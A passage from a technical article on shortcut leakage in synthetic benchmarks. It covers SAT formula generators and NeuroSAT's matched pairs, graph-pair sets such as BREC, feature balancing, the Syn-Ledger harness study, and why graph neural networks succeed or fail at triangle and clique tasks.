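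Adding a feature never makes the most lopsided cell less lopsided. The new feature splits that cell into smaller ones, and the more common label's share in the original cell is the weighted average of its shares in the smaller cells, so at least one of them must have a share at least as high. This is why k tends to rise as features are added, although the three figures in the table are too few to show how fast.

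Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing many such features together is computationally infeasible. The figures in the table alone do not prove this. At their rate of about two hours per dataset's worth of examples, a factor of 55.6 would take about 110 hours, which a well-equipped laboratory could manage. But each figure is a minimum, because it covers only one cell and others may be more lopsided. Also, nobody can list every feature that might predict the label.

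A designer can reduce the number of candidates needed by letting the mix of cells change. With an average P of 0.87, fewer than four times as many candidates would then be enough.

The 2021 benchmark started with about 18 times as many candidates as it kept. By the formula, that is enough to balance any cell with P up to about 0.97 without changing the mix, but not cells as lopsided as the last two in the table. Tolmachev and colleagues do not report how the labels were distributed across cells.

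### When a generator cannot reach every item

So far the missing items have been rare or logically impossible, but for some tasks a fast generator must also leave out valid items. Satisfiability, for example, asks whether some choice of true and false values for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. One such choice proves that the answer is "yes", and a computer can check it quickly. Nobody knows of a similarly short proof for every "no".

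Complexity theorists describe this using two classes of problem, NP and coNP. Every "yes" answer to a problem in NP has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and so does every "no" answer to a problem in coNP. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, with the number of steps growing no faster than some fixed power of the item's size. Satisfiability is NP-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most experts believe that NP and coNP are different, but nobody has proved it.

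Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, proved two results about polynomial-time generators that label their items correctly. Unless NP = coNP, no such generator for an NP-hard problem can produce every possible item, and labelling the items it does produce is an easier problem that is not NP-hard.

The proof uses the generator's own random choices. Anyone with a record of the coin flips that led to an item can rerun the generator with the same flips and confirm that it produces that item with that label. Because the generator is fast, the record is short and the check is quick. Every item the generator can produce therefore has a short proof of its label, whether "yes" or "no". If the generator could produce every item, every "no" would have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP.

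Deciding whether a graph has a clique of a given size is NP-hard if the size can vary. Yehuda and colleagues imagine a generator that makes only planar graphs, which can be drawn on paper without edges crossing. The problem is then easy, because a planar graph cannot contain a clique of more than four nodes. A model with a perfect score on those graphs might be useless on other graphs.

They also constructed an artificial NP-hard problem for which every fast generator produces items whose first bit almost always reveals the label, once the items are long enough. They suspect, but have not proved, that many NP-hard problems have milder versions of this defect.

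A generator from 2026 shows how an easier subproblem can arise in practice. Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026), in *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, generate labelled formulas without solving them. A formula here is a list of clauses, and each clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. For a "yes", the program picks the values of the variables first and then writes clauses that those values satisfy. For a "no", it inserts a small contradiction and surrounds it with other clauses. With two variables, the contradiction would be these four clauses:

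- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or b
- not a or not b

Whatever the values of a and b, one of the four clauses is false. With three variables, the same construction takes eight clauses. The method takes about 7 milliseconds for a pair of formulas with 200 variables, compared with 525 milliseconds for generating formulas and running a solver.

However, such a block appears in every unsatisfiable formula the generator produces and cannot appear in a satisfiable one. A simple program that looks for the block would label all the generator's output correctly without solving satisfiability in general. Gal and colleagues use the formulas as extra training data, not as a benchmark, and acknowledge that synthetic data may introduce bias. A benchmark that reused these formulas would have a severe shortcut.

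### An experiment with database queries

Yehuda and colleagues also tested a common way of producing labelled data on a database problem. The task is to decide whether one query's results include all of another's on every possible database. This problem is NP-complete, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP.

They first labelled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover, then made 99 more from each pair by rewriting the queries in ways that keep the label. For instance, if all the results of query A are among those of query B, adding a condition to A can only shorten its list, so the label stays "yes". They trained five neural networks on 15 million pairs each. On 500,000 new pairs from the same procedure, the networks averaged 94.2%.

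They then used the theorem prover alone to label two other test sets. One contained all 537 million pairs of two-condition queries, and the other contained 250,000 pairs with ten conditions in one query and eight in the other. The networks did worse on both. On the smaller queries, always answering "no" would have scored above 90%. Yehuda and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to exploit some property of the procedure.

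The experiment is a good reason not to use one generator for both training and testing, but it does not isolate the effect in the theorem. The smaller queries have a different balance of labels from the training data. The larger queries are at or beyond the upper end of the training sizes, so they may simply be harder.

The theorem is limited to what a generator can produce as items grow without bound; for small items, a solver can label everything. Yehuda and colleagues stress that they have shown only that fast generators cannot supply fully representative labelled data, not that neural networks cannot learn NP-hard problems. They add that many applications may only require solving the easier subproblem.

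### Why filtering cannot supply the missing items

A filter only selects from a generator's output, so it cannot add items that the generator never makes. If Gal and colleagues' formulas were filtered, every remaining formula labeled "no" would still contain the block of contradictory clauses. A baseline that used only the numbers of variables and clauses might fall to chance accuracy, but a model that looked for the block would still get every answer right.

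The theorem also applies when a fast filter is added, because the generator and filter together form another polynomial-time generator. Filtering can weaken a correlation by changing how often the items the generator can produce appear, but it cannot add new kinds of item to the benchmark.

Altering generated items can sometimes produce items that the generator could not. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, altered formulas in ways that provably keep their labels. For example, when they knew a solution to a formula, they could add or remove alternatives freely as long as each clause kept one that the solution makes true. They searched for alterations that would make a neural network fail, and found that small ones were often enough. Some altered formulas may lie outside the original generator's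 range, but if the alterations take only polynomial time, the combined procedure still cannot produce every formula.

Geisler and colleagues argue that even a slow generator, which labels random items with a solver, may produce datasets with the same weaknesses as a fast one. In principle it can generate every item, but a dataset contains only a tiny fraction of them, and that fraction may look much like a fast generator's output.

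### Why the theorem does not cover triangle detection

A program can find triangles easily by checking every set of three nodes, which takes 161,700 checks for a graph of 100 nodes. So a fast generator can produce every possible graph by flipping a coin for each edge, and then check the result for triangles. The clique task is also easy, because the cliques always have four nodes and a standard search quickly finds the shortest path between them. Even the SimpleLogic puzzles are outside the theorem, since a program can solve them in time proportional to their length.

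Both SimpleLogic generators can in principle produce every puzzle, but they leak the label because some combinations of features and labels are much more common than others. The leaks in these tasks therefore have nothing to do with NP-hardness. A filter can correct the imbalance wherever a cell contains both labels.

Even for an easy task, a generator's design may leave some items out. The earlier proof that the 2021 features are insufficient for the clique task used two cliques attached to a ring of 12 nodes. The 2021 generator would never produce that pair, because a 12-node base has 20 edges in the usual version of the Barabási–Albert process, whereas a ring has 12. The proof still holds for the task as a whole, but how evenly the labels mix within each cell of the benchmark depends on the graphs the generator makes.

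## Changing the generator instead of filtering its output

A filter cannot help when a shortcut feature determines the label of every candidate. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) uses 2,000 logical formulas from SATLIB, a standard collection. The 1,000 satisfiable formulas have 91 clauses each, and the 1,000 unsatisfiable ones have 110. Counting clauses is therefore enough to label every formula correctly, whichever subset a filter keeps.

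The alternative is to generate items whose shortcut features match across the labels. *The Geometry of Logic* does this in one of its tests, where a model judges whether given variable values satisfy a formula. Each of 250 formulas appears twice, once with a solution and once with that solution after one variable is reversed, so the number of clauses is the same for both answers.

### Formulas that differ by one literal

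In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) used matched pairs to train NeuroSAT, a graph neural network that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable. They wanted labels that a model could not predict from crude statistics. Their generator builds each formula from literals, which are variables or their negations.

1. Choose a random clause length, which averages a little over four literals.
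2. Pick that many variables at random and negate each with a probability of one half.
3. Add the clause to the formula and run an ordinary solver. If the formula is still satisfiable, return to step 1.
4. Once a clause makes the formula unsatisfiable, save the formula, then save a copy with one literal of that last clause reversed.

The copy is always satisfiable. The formula had at least one solution before the last clause was added, and every such solution must make all the literals in that clause false, because otherwise the full formula would be satisfiable. Reversing any one of those literals makes the clause true under the earlier solutions, so they satisfy the copy.

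For example, take a formula with these three clauses:

- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or c

The first two clauses force a to be true, and the third then forces c to be true. Adding "not a or not c" makes the formula unsatisfiable, but adding "a or not c" leaves it satisfiable.

Both formulas in a pair have the same number of clauses, the same clause lengths and the same variables in the same places. A classifier limited to these features must give both formulas the same label, so it gets exactly one of them right. Every cell therefore has equal numbers of both labels, even if it contains only one pair. This avoids a problem with filtering, where detailed features can leave an item alone in its cell with nothing to balance it against.

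The generator takes more computing time because it runs the solver after each clause, and a formula with 40 variables has almost 200 clauses on average. The theorem about fast generators does not apply to this generator because it relies on a solver.

### What networks learned from the pairs

With 40 variables, the two formulas in a pair differ in one literal out of about 1,000. Selsam and colleagues could not get an LSTM, an older type of neural network, above 50% accuracy even on its training data. NeuroSAT reached 85% on new formulas of this size after training on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables.

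Selsam and colleagues could also extract a solution from the network's internal state for 70% of the satisfiable test formulas. This is better evidence than the accuracy, because a shortcut that predicts the label would not normally supply a solution. The same network, trained only on the random pairs, solved 85% of 4,888 satisfiable formulas encoding problems about small graphs, such as finding cliques.

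In *G4SATBench*, Li, Guo and Si (2023) compared the pairs with six other families of formulas, training and testing a network on each. On medium-sized formulas, NeuroSAT scored 78.0% on the pairs and between 84.9% and 99.8% on the other families. They attribute the low score to the two formulas in each pair differing by only one literal. The gap does not prove that the other families contain shortcuts, since they also differ in structure. On smaller formulas, NeuroSAT scored 96.0% on the pairs and 96.3% on ordinary random formulas with three literals per clause.

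A designer can also match a few features more easily by holding them constant. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues, 2025) uses random formulas with 100 variables and 426 clauses. In its test set, 53.5% of the formulas are satisfiable. Because all the formulas have the same number of variables and clauses, neither count can predict the label. Other features, such as how often each variable appears, can still vary, and only the pairs match those as well.

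### How a pairing procedure leaves a trace

Selsam and colleagues made a second set of pairs that also differ by one literal, but in a predictable place. Each unsatisfiable formula contains one of three small contradictions, and its partner contains the same clauses with one literal reversed. This pairing procedure created a perfect shortcut even though all the simple counts matched. A network with NeuroSAT's design reached 100% accuracy on new pairs, seemingly by recognizing the contradictions. Selsam and colleagues found no evidence that it had learned a general way to prove formulas unsatisfiable.

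The original pairs probably contain a much fainter trace. In the small example, the variable a appears twice as itself and twice negated in the unsatisfiable formula, but three times as itself and once negated in the satisfiable one. Something similar should happen often, because the earlier clauses force a value on every variable in the last clause and tend to contain the literal that agrees with that value more often than its opposite. Reversing a literal in the last clause then replaces the less common literal with the more common one. A change to one literal in 1,000 would barely help a classifier that sees one formula at a time, but someone who could compare both formulas in a pair might often pick the satisfiable one.

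The solver-free generator that Gal and colleagues published in 2026 matches features for a different purpose, which is to produce useful training data for a target benchmark. It copies the benchmark's clause lengths, how often each variable appears, and how many literals in each clause are true under a chosen set of values. A network trained on generic random formulas stayed near chance on the benchmark's easy formulas, no matter how many it trained on. Training on 10,000 matched formulas brought accuracy to 64.0%.

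A network that had only learned to detect this generator's block of contradictory clauses would classify almost all the benchmark's random formulas as satisfiable and score about 50%, so this network must have learned something more. Still, Gal and colleagues warn that models may overfit to regularities of the generator, and that matched statistics do not reproduce the hidden structure of industrial formulas.

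### Pairs of graphs with the same counts

Graph researchers have built similar pairs to test which graphs neural networks can distinguish. The best-known recent set is BREC, from Wang and Zhang's *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness* (2023). It has 400 pairs of graphs, with 10 to 198 nodes each, that the basic Weisfeiler–Leman test cannot distinguish.

If two graphs have the same collection of colours after each of the first two rounds of recolouring, the 2021 baseline cannot separate them either. A node's colour encodes its degree after one round, and also its neighbours' degrees after two. The graphs therefore have the same number of nodes of each degree and the same number of edges between each pair of degrees, and these counts determine all the features the baseline uses.

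BREC has no labels. Wang and Zhang train a separate network on each pair to give the two graphs different outputs, then check whether the difference is larger than the variation between renumbered copies of one graph. The 23 models they tested separated 41.5% to 70.2% of the pairs. This score measures whether a network can tell two particular graphs apart, not whether it can learn a property, such as containing a triangle, and recognize it in new graphs.

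An older set called EXP does have labels, but it shows how pairing can reduce variety. Each of its 1,200 graphs consists of a core that determines the label and an extra part that is the same in both graphs of a pair. The set has only three substantially different pairs of cores, so a network could label the graphs by learning to recognize six shapes. Most recent networks score nearly 100%. BREC is far more varied, but 140 of its 400 pairs consist of graphs in which every node has the same degree, which is unusual in real-world graphs.

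Matching also covers only the features the designer chose. *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tests networks that receive extra numbers describing each node's position in the graph. It reports that a single layer is enough to separate most of the BREC pairs that the basic test cannot.

A designer could write a program that makes labelled pairs for the triangle task by swapping edges. The program picks two edges, a–b and c–d, where b and d have the same degree, and replaces them with a–d and c–b, provided that neither new edge already exists. Every node keeps its degree, and the number of edges between nodes of any two given degrees stays the same, so none of the 2021 features change. The program keeps the original and swapped graphs as a pair if one has exactly one triangle and the other has none. For example, one swap turns the triangle and separate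 four-node cycle from the earlier proof into the seven-node cycle.

If the program always started with a triangle and removed it by swapping, any trace of swapping would appear only in the "no" graphs. Starting half the pairs from graphs without a triangle would make swapped graphs equally common under both labels. This would not remove differences that come with the triangle itself, such as a change in the number of four-node cycles.

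### Controlling how often each feature value appears

When a designer cannot build pairs, they can control the distribution of each feature. Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, did this for models that write programs. They call a feature whose distribution matters a salient variable, and they accept each candidate s with probability

g(s) = (P_min + ε) / (P(v(s)) + ε)

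Here v(s) is the candidate's value for the feature, P is the share of candidates with that value, P_min is the share with the rarest value, and ε is a small constant. If 60% of candidate graphs have 10 edges, 30% have 11 and 10% have 12, then with ε = 0 the program accepts one-sixth of the first group, one-third of the second and all of the third. This keeps 30% of the candidates and makes the three edge counts equally common. With ε = 0.1 the program keeps 42%, but the three counts then make up 41%, 36% and 24% of the accepted graphs.

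This rule is also a filter, but it selects by feature values instead of a classifier's errors. Evenly spread edge counts can still predict the label unless the designer applies the rule to combinations of edge count and label. *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) describes the same rule for combinations of several variables. If one combination never occurs, P_min is zero, and with ε = 0 the program accepts nothing.

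Shin and colleagues also changed a generator directly. Their main task uses Karel, a teaching language in which a program moves a robot around a grid with walls and markers. A model is given five grids as they were before and after a program ran, and must write a program that works on those five and on a sixth. Their model succeeded on 73.5% of the usual test set. They then kept the test programs but drew new grids, spreading features such as grid size and the share of cells with walls as evenly as possible. On the new grids, the model's success rate fell to 27.9%.

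Training on evenly spread grids fixed most of this. On 12 narrower test sets, each with its own mix of walls and markers, the retrained model scored between 57% and 80%, 42 to 69 percentage points more than the original. The benefit was less clear on 36 exercises from real programming courses. The retrained model solved seven and the original solved four, but when both had trained with varying numbers of example grids, the original solved 12 and the retrained model solved 11. The real exercises resembled the original data in the features that Shin and colleagues had evened out, so evening out those features made them less realistic in the training data.

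Shin and colleagues say that having to choose the variables by hand is a core limitation, and one of their tests illustrates it. The original model solved 99.2% of the usual test programs that contained only actions, with no loops or conditions, but just 16% of programs with a single action. They then found that every program in the original data had at least two actions and at least one "move". Adding new programs of every length from 1 to 20 raised accuracy on single-action programs only from 16% to 20%.

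### Presenting the same tasks in two ways

If the shortcuts are in how a task is presented, a generator can keep the task and change the presentation. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built Syn-Ledger for this purpose in *Bad Genius*. It has 320 arithmetic questions, each with 12 documents, two of which contain the figures needed for the answer. Five features of a document can vary without changing its content: its file name, folder depth, rank in search results, file format, and whether the important records come first or last.

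For each feature, seven-eighths of the needed documents in the released version have the favourable value, such as a short file name. In the balanced version, every combination of the five features occurs equally often, and one-sixth of the documents with each combination are needed ones. The features therefore cannot identify a needed document, alone or together. A program recomputes every answer from the documents in both versions to check that the tasks have not changed.

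Zhu and colleagues tested the same language model with several harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and controls its tools. HarnessEvolve and CHASE automatically revise a harness to raise its score. CHASE, which Zhu and colleagues developed, also uses a second AI agent to look for changes in presentation that eliminate the improvement. The table gives accuracy on 208 tasks.

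| Harness | Released version | Balanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 81.9% | 15.2% |
| After HarnessEvolve | 93.6% | 18.3% |
| After CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% |

The starting harness's drop of 67 points reflects both its reliance on shortcuts and the added difficulty of the balanced tasks. An agent may make only 12 tool calls per task, and balancing puts more of the needed records low in the search results or in the second half of a file, where they take extra calls to reach. Comparing improvements over the starting harness partly accounts for this difficulty. HarnessEvolve's improvement shrank from 11.7 points to 3.0, which is within the margin of error, while CHASE's grew from 5.3 to 23.1.

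The balancing also creates a new pattern. Within each task, the two needed documents have opposite values on all five features, and each shares its values with five of the other ten documents. An agent that knew this and had found one needed document could narrow its search for the second from 11 documents to six.

### When filtering is the better choice

Matched pairs require a small change that reliably flips the answer and leaves the shortcut features unchanged. Reversing a literal does this for formulas, and the workers who wrote WinoGrande's twin sentences did something similar by hand. For many other tasks, nobody knows of such a change. To pair VSI-Bench's questions about room videos, for example, a designer would need a second room with the same description but a different answer.

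Filtering also has an advantage when the designer does not know which features leak the label, because the classifier finds the ones that predict it. Zhu and colleagues could balance Syn-Ledger because they had planted its shortcuts. They argue that shortcuts in realistic benchmarks can escape both manual inspection and automated checks, which is why CHASE searches for them.

Filtering may be less work when leakage is moderate and candidates are easy to generate, and it avoids the unusual items that a special construction can produce. Redesigning the generator is worth the effort when most cells have only one label. A designer can also combine the two by first matching the known features, then filtering whole pairs with a baseline that uses other features.

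### Auditing a redesigned generator

An insufficient baseline is as useful for checking a new generator as for filtering an old one's output. If the baseline uses only matched features, its accuracy on complete pairs must be exactly 50%. Any other result indicates a mistake, such as a broken pair or a bug in the code that computes the features. This check tests the software, but it cannot detect a new shortcut.

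To look for traces of the pairing procedure, the designer has to train the baseline on features that the procedure did not match. These could include the number of four-node cycles for the triangle pairs, and how unevenly each variable's occurrences split between plain and negated forms for NeuroSAT's formulas. The features should still not be enough to solve the task.

Both items of a pair, like other near-duplicates, need to stay in the same fold during cross-validation, because splitting them could cause errors that hide a leak. The audit also needs enough items to detect small leaks. With 10,000 independent test items, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is half a percentage point, so a one-point leak would be barely distinguishable from chance.

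## What a score on the filtered benchmark shows

When a network scores 95% on filtered triangle graphs, the natural conclusion is that it can recognize triangles. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The insufficient baseline's features cannot determine the label.
2. In the filtered set, those features no longer predict the label.
3. No other shortcut remains.
4. The labels are correct.
5. The filtered items still represent the task.

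A low score suggests that the model lacks the ability, provided the labels are correct and the items are representative. Leftover shortcuts matter less here than they do for a high score, because they usually make a benchmark easier for a model trained on similar data and so are unlikely to explain a failure. The model must also have had a fair chance to learn, since a network that is too small or badly trained may fail even if its design suits the task.

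### The 2021 results

Tolmachev and colleagues trained three standard graph neural networks on the filtered graphs. The networks differ in how each node combines its neighbours' lists of numbers. A graph convolutional network (GCN) averages the lists, a graph attention network (GAT) averages them using learned weights, and a graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds them up. The team tested each network on three alternative inputs: the same numbers for every node, the node's degree, and the degree plus a number that identifies the node.

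They also tested two older methods that measure how similar two graphs are. The Weisfeiler–Leman kernel compares the colours that the Weisfeiler–Leman test assigns to nodes, and the graphlet kernel compares samples of small subgraphs. They proposed a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In its plain form, each node can use information from every other node. The version with an adjacency mask limits each node to information from its neighbours in the first two of the four layers.

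| Model and input | Triangles | Clique distance |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, identical nodes | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GCN, degrees | 75.7% | 83.2% |
| GCN, degrees and identity | 80.4% | 83.4% |
| GIN, identical nodes | 74.1% | 97.0% |
| GIN, degrees | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| GIN, degrees and identity | 70.5% | 100.0% |
| GAT, identical nodes | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GAT, degrees | 88.5% | 99.9% |
| GAT, degrees and identity | 94.1% | 100.0% |
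| Weisfeiler–Leman kernel | 67.2% | 73.1% |
| Graphlet kernel | 99.6% | 60.3% |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 70.0% |
| Transformer with adjacency mask | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Tolmachev and colleagues expected a good method to reach 100% on both tasks and concluded that graph neural networks cannot reliably extract the shape of a graph. The triangle column fits that conclusion better than the clique column, where GIN and GAT were almost perfect when given node degrees.

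### Why two networks scored exactly 50%

The scores of exactly 50.0% probably follow from the input alone. If every node starts with the same list of numbers, averaging its neighbours' lists gives that same list, so all the nodes stay identical through every layer in any graph. If the network also averages over the nodes to produce its answer, it gives every graph the same answer. The same is true of weighted averages whose weights add up to one, as in a GAT. Such a network could not tell a dense graph from a sparse one, so its score is not evidence about triangles in particular.

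*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018), which introduced GIN, had already described this effect. On graphs of online discussions where every node had the same input, networks that average over neighbours scored 50.0% with two classes and 20.0% with five. GIN scored 92.4% and 57.5% because it sums over neighbours, and a sum of identical inputs grows with the number of neighbours, which is the node's degree. When degrees were given as input, an averaging network scored 71.2% and 41.3%.

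### What the gain from degree input could mean

The GCN rose from 50.0% to 75.7% on triangles because the degrees were the first useful information it received. How the network used them is less clear.

The GCN with degree inputs may have used leakage that remained after filtering. It averages the degrees of neighbouring nodes, which is close to the information in the baseline's features. Features that don't fully determine the labels can still predict most of them, and the filter may have reversed the original correlation. If the filter kept every graph the baseline misclassified and one in 20 of the rest, the opposite of the baseline's rule would be right for about 75% of the filtered graphs. The GCN with degree inputs and the first two versions of GIN all scored between 74% and 76%. The real sampling weights are unpublished, so this match may be a coincidence.

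The network may also have learned something about shape. If the Weisfeiler–Leman test gives every node in an irregular graph its own colour, each colour identifies one node. For example, if the red node has a blue and a green neighbour, and the blue node also has a green neighbour, the three must form a triangle because there is only one green node. This inference fails when several nodes share a colour, as they do in the seven-node pair.

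A re-audit with a fresh baseline would help separate these explanations. On the 1,000 test graphs, the baseline's accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If it scored about 75%, leakage could account for the whole gain. Even if it scored about 50%, a more flexible classifier might still find some leakage. Tolmachev and colleagues report no re-audit, so we cannot tell from their results whether the gain comes from topology or leakage. The graphs are public, so anyone could run one.

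The Weisfeiler–Leman kernel is the closest published substitute, because two rounds of recolouring capture everything in the baseline's features. A classifier using it scored 67.2% on triangles and 73.1% on clique distance, so some information in the colours still predicted the labels after filtering. But further rounds add information that the baseline lacked, and some of it may be legitimate evidence of the graph's shape, so these scores make leakage plausible but don't measure it.

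### Limits of message-passing networks

GCN, GAT and GIN are message-passing networks, in which each node receives information about the graph only through its neighbours. Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020) proved in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* that these networks cannot count any connected pattern of three or more nodes if copies with extra edges between the pattern's nodes are excluded. If those copies are included, the networks can count stars, in which one node connects to several others. Stars can be counted from node degrees, but counting triangles requires knowing whether two neighbours of a node are also neighbours of each other.

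*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) explains that adding layers does not remove the limit, because the limit comes from the messages that nodes exchange. Two nodes in identical surroundings receive identical messages in every round.

The clique task is different because message passing can carry information about distance along a path. In the earlier example with a 12-node ring, the two nodes that belong to cliques have five edges each, so they are recognizable after one round of message passing. If they are two steps apart, the node between them has two such neighbours, whereas no node does if they are six steps apart. Message passing can therefore distinguish these graphs, although the baseline's counts cannot. This makes GIN's high clique scores unsurprising but does not prove that GIN solved the task this way.

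The theorem is about the worst case, and Chen and colleagues stress that it cannot predict average performance. They trained networks to count triangles and measured the squared error, scaled so that always guessing the average count gives an error of 1. On random graphs, GIN's best error was 0.12, so it accounted for 88% of the variation in triangle counts even though it provably cannot count triangles. It probably relied on denser graphs tending to have more triangles. On regular graphs, where every node has the same degree, its error rose to 0.47. Its error in counting three-pointed stars was below 0.001 on both kinds of graph.

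These results are a reason to be cautious about high scores on unfiltered random graphs. They also make low scores harder to interpret, because a theorem about some graphs does not explain a failure on others. For example, the Weisfeiler–Leman test can distinguish almost all random graphs, but *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (2021) notes that it cannot distinguish any two regular graphs of the same size and degree.

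### Did the networks have a fair chance to learn?

The 2021 table contains evidence that the theoretical limit was not GIN's main problem. A GAT with degree inputs scored 88.5% on triangles, although it cannot separate any two graphs that the Weisfeiler–Leman test cannot separate. The test's colours must therefore contain enough information to label roughly that share of the graphs correctly. A GIN can in principle separate every pair of graphs that the test separates, so its score of 75.0% was more than 13 points below what its design allows, apart from sampling error.

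A direct calculation could show how much the limit matters. *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (2022) computes an upper bound on the accuracy of message-passing networks for several popular datasets. The calculation works like the earlier formula for cells, except that each cell holds all the graphs that the test cannot tell apart. If the bound for the filtered triangle graphs were 99%, the networks' failures would be due mostly to learning rather than to the limit.

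Results with node identities support the same conclusion. *Random Features Strengthen Graph Neural Networks* (2020) explains that random node features let a network distinguish a node in a cycle of three from one in a cycle of six, which it cannot do from degrees alone. Unique node numbers also make this possible, but adding them lowered GIN's triangle score from 75.0% to 70.5%, while GAT's rose to 94.1%. Because the numbers are arbitrary, a network must learn from 10,000 graphs to keep track of nodes by their numbers while ignoring the particular values.

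Tolmachev and colleagues helped their transformer learn this by shuffling the node numbers. With an adjacency mask in two layers, it scored 100% on triangles with shuffling and 86.7% without. Their text gives the score without shuffling as above 99%, which does not match their table. They describe shuffling as part of their method and do not report results for a standard graph network trained with it. The difference between the transformer's 100% and the GAT's 94.1% may therefore come partly from training.

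The networks were also small. They had six layers and otherwise used settings from *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* (Dwivedi, Joshi and colleagues, 2020), which limited each network to about 100,000 parameters. That paper compared designs on equal terms and did not search for the best settings for each. In its tests, ordinary message-passing networks beat theoretically stronger ones on seven datasets, partly because the stronger ones were hard to train. A low score under such a limit is good evidence about that configuration, but weaker evidence about the whole design.

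### Networks that can find triangles

Several newer designs avoid the limit. Chen and colleagues tested PPGN, a network that keeps information about pairs of nodes, and their own Local Relational Pooling, which examines each node together with its surroundings. On both random and regular graphs, PPGN's best error in counting triangles was below 0.00001, and a deep version of Local Relational Pooling had an error below 0.0001. Because PPGN works with pairs, its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes and its running time with the cube, according to Dwivedi and colleagues.

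Adding information about small patterns to the input takes less computation. *Improving Graph Neural Network Expressivity via Subgraph Isomorphism Counting* (Bouritsas, Frasca and colleagues, 2020) does this and proves that the resulting network can distinguish more graphs than the Weisfeiler–Leman test. For triangle detection, though, an input that includes triangle counts already contains the answer. A perfect score would show that the network can use the counts it was given, not that it can detect triangles from the edges, as it would for PPGN.

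*Message passing all the way up* (2022) argues that many networks described as going "beyond" message passing still use it, on a modified graph. The failure in the 2021 table is therefore best understood as one of message passing on the original graph with little or no extra information.

More recent results are mixed. *MANTRA* (2024) found that networks built for higher-dimensional structures generally beat graph networks at recognizing simple properties of surfaces, but also struggled. *End-to-End Subgraph Detection with GraphDETR* (2026) trained a system to locate subgraphs. On one synthetic dataset, the system got 81.8% exactly right with a GCN encoder and 89.6% with GraphGPS, a newer design. *Topological Deep Learning Challenge 2026* (Bernárdez, Telyatnikov and Papillon, 2026) ranked 65 models by their error in counting triangles. Fourteen of the bottom 17 were graph neural networks,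 but the last-place model was a topological network, which is meant to capture more than pairwise connections.

### Shortcuts that no partial baseline can detect

Even a perfect re-audit would not rule out other shortcuts. Feng and colleagues designed two versions of SNLI to show why a baseline's failure cannot rule them out.

In the simpler version, every item appears three times, once with each label, and the name of the label replaces the premise. A hypothesis-only classifier gets the same sentence with three different labels, so it cannot beat chance. A model that uses the premise labels every item correctly without understanding either sentence.

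A premise-only classifier would expose that trick, so their other version uses the pairs of code words mentioned earlier. Each premise gets A, C or E, each hypothesis gets B, D or F, and the label depends on the combination:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
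| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and every column, so if the nine combinations are equally common, knowing the code word from only one sentence leaves all three labels equally likely.

The same thing can happen by accident. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a young boy smiling at a camera, and the hypothesis is that he is crying. The hypothesis-only model predicted "entailment" because similar hypotheses in the training data often had that label. When Feng and colleagues added only the word "camera" from the premise, the model switched to the correct answer, "contradiction", without access to the fact that the boy was smiling. The word had become a clue because premises in the training data that mention a camera often describe someone smiling.

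A partial baseline tests one guess about where a shortcut might be, which in the graph tasks is the degree and edge counts. *Graph Reasoning Networks* (2024) reports a result that may involve a different kind of clue. A plain graph network failed to detect triangles and squares in random graphs but did better at identifying whether a graph was connected. The paper suggests that the network may have been "exploiting other correlated information".

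Synthetic graph datasets can also be vulnerable to memorization. PATTERN, a dataset from Dwivedi and colleagues, contains graphs with small patterns hidden in them, and the task is to identify the nodes that belong to those patterns. The generator draws the patterns from a fixed pool, so a network could learn to recognize the ones in that pool. *PATTERN Can Be Solved from Memory* (2026) tests networks on patterns they have not seen. A filter based on degree counts would not necessarily detect such memorization.

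The transformer's 100% on triangles is stronger evidence against a shortcut than 80% would be, because most correlations have exceptions. But some shortcuts have no exceptions, as the agent-failure benchmarks and the formulas with a built-in contradiction showed. A more direct test would use pairs of graphs made by the edge swaps described earlier. If the trained transformer labelled both graphs correctly in thousands of such pairs, the baseline's features could not explain its success.

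The transformer could plausibly succeed legitimately. Each node's starting numbers include a sum over its neighbours, and attention compares nodes with each other. The network could therefore learn to detect when two connected nodes share a neighbour, which is what makes a triangle.

### Why exact labels matter for hard items

As the HellaSwag questions showed, a filter that preferentially keeps items a classifier gets wrong also tends to keep mislabelled items. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 yes-or-no items have the wrong recorded answer, and that a classifier finds the true answer 87% of the time. It will disagree with the recorded answer on about 17 of the 20 mislabelled items and 127 of the other 980. Mislabelled items therefore make up 12% of the classifier's apparent errors, compared with 2% of the original set. If the classifier were right 98% of the time, they would make up half of its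 apparent errors.

The usual objection to filtered benchmarks is that the remaining items may be ambiguous or mislabelled, and it gets stronger as the filter improves. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found evidence of this in the validation sets of SNLI and MNLI, where five people had labelled each item. When the filter used a better model, these people had agreed less on the items that remained. Agreement was consistently high for the items removed in the first round. Low agreement can mean that an item is difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which.

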